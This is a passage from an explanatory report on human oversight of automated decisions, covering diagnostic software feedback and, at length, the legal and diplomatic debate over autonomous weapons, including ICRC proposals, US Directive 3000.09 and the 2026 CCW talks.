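Diagnosis mainly lacks fast feedback. A missed cancer may take two years to appear, and the radiologist who missed it may never hear of it. The software also can't proceed in small steps and correct itself, because a patient either gets a referral or doesn't. Designers can limit the scope of the task. For example, IDx-DR answers one question about people with no history of diabetic retinopathy. But each answer within that scope still takes full effect.

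Patients can be examined another way when the software detects that it has failed. In the IDx-DR trial, the software could not produce a usable result for about 4% of participants, who would need another kind of examination. It gives no such signal when it wrongly clears a diseased eye. A radiologist can, at least in principle, overrule a bad suggestion on a mammogram, but a patient who feels well and has been cleared by software has no reason to seek another examination.

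Since single errors stay hidden, the feedback has to come from groups of patients. The MASAI trial provided it for one version of one program, and required following 100,000 women for two years. A clinic that screens eyes automatically could get some of this feedback sooner by sending a specialist a random sample of the patients the software had cleared. At the rates in the pivotal trial, about 4 in every 100 would have the disease. If the specialist examined a few hundred patients and found the disease in 8 of every 100, the clinic would have good reason to suspect the software, and the patients found to have it could get treatment.

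## Human control over the use of force

An insulin pump can make up for a poor dose with the next one, but a missile strike is a single large action that cannot be undone. Armed forces nevertheless have weapons that can carry out an attack without anyone's approval. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss which decisions people must still make.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law that protects people in war, calls a weapon autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. According to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the users of such a weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where. This is because they give it a description, called a target profile, instead of a particular target. The profile might combine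 a shape, a heat pattern and a radio signal, and the weapon attacks whatever its sensors match to it. An autonomous weapon doesn't need AI, as the Turkish broadcaster A News points out, and a drone whose pilot picks every target is not autonomous.

### From the mission to the impact

Suppose Vera, an army officer, has to stop enemy tanks from crossing a valley. She has a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area until it detects a target and then dives into it. Her judgement can enter at seven points:

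1. She sets the target type: tanks, and not vehicles in general.
2. She marks out the area, a stretch of valley 6 kilometres by 4 that the farmers have left.
3. She sets the duration at 30 minutes, because the farmers may come back.
4. She limits the number of attacks by choosing a single drone, which can strike only once.
5. She launches it.
6. Twenty minutes later, the drone detects something that matches the profile. In approval mode, it sends her a picture and waits for her answer. In autonomous mode, it dives.
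7. She can abort the dive if she is watching, the radio link works and she notices a mistake within a few seconds.

In autonomous mode, the launch is the last thing she has to do. At that moment she knows that the drone may destroy a tank somewhere within 24 square kilometres in the next half hour, but not which tank or what will be near it. A tank would still match the target profile if it were parked against a barn where a family was sheltering, or if its crew were climbing out to surrender.

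International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid disproportionate civilian harm, and to take feasible precautions. Choosing tanks helps Vera distinguish military targets from civilians, but whether she avoids disproportionate harm depends on what is beside the tank when the drone dives.

Limits on time and area can partly make up for the lack of human approval. Suppose twelve civilian vehicles an hour enter the valley and the drone mistakes one in a hundred for a tank. If no real tank appears, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is about 6% in half an hour and 62% in eight hours. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which would be false if the drone mistook every combine harvester for a tank. It would then attack the first harvester that entered the valley.

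Sometimes people have no time to approve or abort the use of force. In a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore's delegate described an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, and doubted that anyone could intervene meaningfully while it operates. As with emergency braking, people then have to exercise their judgement beforehand, by setting limits.

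### When a person approves every strike

In approval mode, Vera's drone does not meet the ICRC's description of an autonomous weapon, because it cannot attack until she agrees. Software can also propose targets long before anyone launches a weapon, by combining images, phone records and other intelligence into a list for an officer to approve. In both cases, how much control the approval provides depends on how much time and information the person has when deciding.

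Israeli intelligence officers told journalists in 2024 that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender marked as a suspected militant. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined every target independently. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 strikes in an hour. Twenty seconds may be long enough to see that a picture shows a man, but not to find out whether he is a fighter or who else is in the building.

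Vera's picture would show her the tank but not the inside of the barn. To learn about the family, she would need someone who had watched the barn earlier, and enough time to ask. If nearly all the earlier pictures had shown lawful targets, she might approve this one out of habit, without asking.

Most of the diplomacy does not address this arrangement. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. An army could avoid such a definition by requiring an officer to approve every strike, even if the officer had only 20 seconds to decide. The GDPR creates a similar temptation, because its restriction on automated decisions applies only to those based "solely" on automated processing.

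### Two formulas for human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, and the coalition Stop Killer Robots call for "meaningful human control", a phrase they use less technically than philosophers do. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) treats the user's functional understanding of the weapon as a key part of such control, so Vera would need to know what the drone tends to mistake for a tank. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks for a ban on systems that inherently lack such control, and cares less about what the treaty calls it. Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch also want to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

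The United States uses a different formula. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department revised it in January 2023, and that version was still current in spring 2026. The directive does not require a person to control every strike, though many people have read it that way. A 2018 US government paper explains that the appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the setting and even the function within one weapon. People can exercise judgement when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

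The directive requires tests showing that the weapon finishes its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and that it otherwise stops or requests further instructions. Operators must have training in the weapon's limits. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them, though the deputy secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. Congress has since required the department to report changes to the directive and any waivers.

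### What the expert group adopted in September

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted a set of "elements" for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the elements to a preparatory meeting, as transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements require "control and human judgment" to ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complies with the law of armed conflict.

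Earlier drafts used "human judgement and control", and the change of order was deliberate. Israel's delegate said that people could read the old phrase as requiring continuous human control while the weapon operates. The British delegate argued that control by people is only one of the controls an armed force needs, and that human judgement is the critical part. Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" to apply to both nouns.

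In Vera's case, software that keeps the drone inside the valley is a form of control, even though no one exercises it during the flight. The new wording requires only that someone judge beforehand that this boundary and the other limits would make the attack lawful. A lawyer could have argued that the old wording also required Vera to keep watching.

The ICRC's delegate said in the same debate that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack. The ICRC disagrees with some governments mainly about how firm the limits should be. It wanted every army to apply at least the draft's measures on targets, time, space and deactivation. Canada's delegate replied that these measures should depend on context, were not existing obligations, and did not all have to be applied together.

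The experts also had to settle what counts as an autonomous weapon. According to a transcript published by the United Nations, In den Bosch explained on the last day that the test is what a system can do, not what its makers designed it to do. A drone with an autonomous mode would therefore count even if its makers meant that mode as a backup. He also distinguished a class of targets from a group that people have picked out. Vera's drone falls within the definition if it can choose among any tanks in the valley, but it would apparently fall outside if it could attack only a particular column she had identified.

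Some provisions were cut in the final week. Austria's delegate complained that paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. France said that limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters were missing. Such an explicit rule would have barred designers from letting Vera's drone move on to the next valley when it found no tanks in the first. Without one, such an attack could still be unlawful, but someone would have to show that it broke a more general rule.

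The formulas differ most when the mission is less careful than Vera's. Suppose she also considers sending drones for three days, without a radio link, to attack any vehicle carrying soldiers near a town, or sending one to attack people with rifles:

| Formula | Tanks in the valley for 30 minutes | Vehicles carrying soldiers near a town for three days | People with rifles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, as the campaigners use it | Probably allowed, if Vera understands the drone and can limit its effects | Prohibited | Prohibited |
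| The ICRC's proposals | Allowed within strict limits | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed after testing and any required review | Not ruled out, if the weapon passes the same steps and a commander judges the attack lawful | Not ruled out, on the same conditions |
| The experts' text of September 2026 | Allowed if people judge that the effects will be lawful | Allowed only if people can anticipate the effects well enough to comply with the law | No separate ban, but the same test applies |

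None of them would require Vera to approve the dive in the first case, so the argument for a treaty has to rest mainly on the other two.

### A new treaty or the existing law

The case for a binding treaty begins with gaps in humanitarian law. The law prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, but it does not specify how long a drone may search or what it may search for. Each army can decide both for itself, and Austria warned that differing national interpretations would undermine the law.

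The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two clearer limits, one of which is a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. An intention to surrender is much harder to recognise than a rifle, which might be detectable from the air.

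The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus, by contrast, becomes a military target while it carries soldiers and stops being one afterwards. A target profile written while the soldiers were on board may still match the bus when it carries schoolchildren. Rules like these would also be easier to apply than a general duty, because a lawyer could check a target profile before anyone launched the weapon.

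The main objection to a treaty is that it binds only the states that join it. If the leading military powers stayed out, the armies that most need the rule could continue as before, while those that complied might be at a disadvantage. Inspectors would also find it hard to verify a ban on autonomous modes, because a software update could add such a mode to a drone that previously waited for human approval. Still, a treaty might make such weapons harder to buy and embarrassing to use, even for states outside it.

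Russia's delegate told the September preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons, that he saw no convincing reason for further restrictions, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. The American delegate proposed clarifying how the existing rules apply and having states voluntarily exchange information about how they implement them. India wanted any framework to leave room for legitimate research and to reflect countries' different security needs.

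This argument is strongest on practical grounds. Vera's attack is unlawful if it would do disproportionate harm, whichever machine carries it out, and a rule about machines might become outdated sooner than a rule about harm. Guidance can also go into technical detail and win support from countries that own the weapons. A treaty that required human approval would make Singapore's air-defence system useless when it was needed most.

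But guidance that lets each state choose its own form of control gives outsiders little to check. Bangladesh's delegate complained that draft phrases such as "can limit" could turn essential safeguards into options. The duty to anticipate a weapon's effects is also hard to enforce afterwards. If Vera's drone hits a school bus, she can truthfully say that she did not expect it, and investigators have to decide whether she should have. A fixed limit on target types would make breaches easier to prove. It could also narrow the responsibility gap, because whoever approved a forbidden target profile would be answerable for it.

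### Whether autonomy would make attacks more precise

A drone does not get frightened, tired or angry, and it can wait because it has no life of its own to protect. Without the drone, Vera might shell the whole valley to stop the tanks, which could also destroy the barn. Russia's delegate claimed that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm from their use. The UN General Assembly accepted a weaker claim in resolution 80/57, that new technologies could help protect civilians better "in certain circumstances".

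The main objection is that a precise weapon can still select the wrong target. A drone that hits within a metre of its aim point will destroy a school bus if it mistakes the bus for a troop carrier. How often such mistakes happen depends as much on what is in the area as on the weapon. Suppose, with invented figures, that Vera's drone recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of tractors for tanks. In an area with 4 tanks and 20 tractors, about 5% of the objects it identified as tanks would be tractors. In an area with 1 tank and 200 tractors, about two thirds would be tractors, although the manufacturer could truthfully advertise the same accuracy for both areas.

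These mistakes would have to be compared with those of soldiers who chose targets themselves in the same conditions, but armies rarely publish the information needed for this comparison. A News notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in an individual attack. Even if autonomous weapons did less harm per attack, they might do more in total if they made attacks so cheap that armies launched more of them. The claim about precision is plausible when the targets are tanks in empty country or missiles over the sea, but much less so when they are people in a town.

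### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

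Under its new mandate, the expert group will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Under the previous mandate, the group only had to formulate elements of an instrument. The new mandate doesn't commit any state to accept a treaty.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", according to A News. It urged states to act on the call for negotiations in a resolution that 163 of them had supported in a General Assembly committee in October.

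It is less certain which states prevented a negotiating mandate. RTS names the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, also names Israel and reports that around 100 countries supported such rules.

The September statements confirm this most clearly for Russia, which wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. The American delegate asked for several more years and more meetings, without explicitly rejecting negotiations. Israel's recorded objections in the September debate concerned the wording on human control, so they do not establish its position on the mandate. India and Türkiye, which the November reports leave out, had also expressed reservations. India wanted the group to continue deliberating, and Türkiye opposed using its work as a step towards a binding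 instrument. China called for a mandate acceptable to everyone, which could mean either negotiations or continued discussion.

The CCW decides by consensus, so a single party can block a proposal. After the 2021 Review Conference, Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for preventing negotiations. The experts' recommendation in 2028 will also require consensus.

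Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as countries did for the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums. Negotiations in the General Assembly could produce a treaty with the ICRC's two limits sooner, but the states that refused to negotiate in Geneva would not have to sign it.
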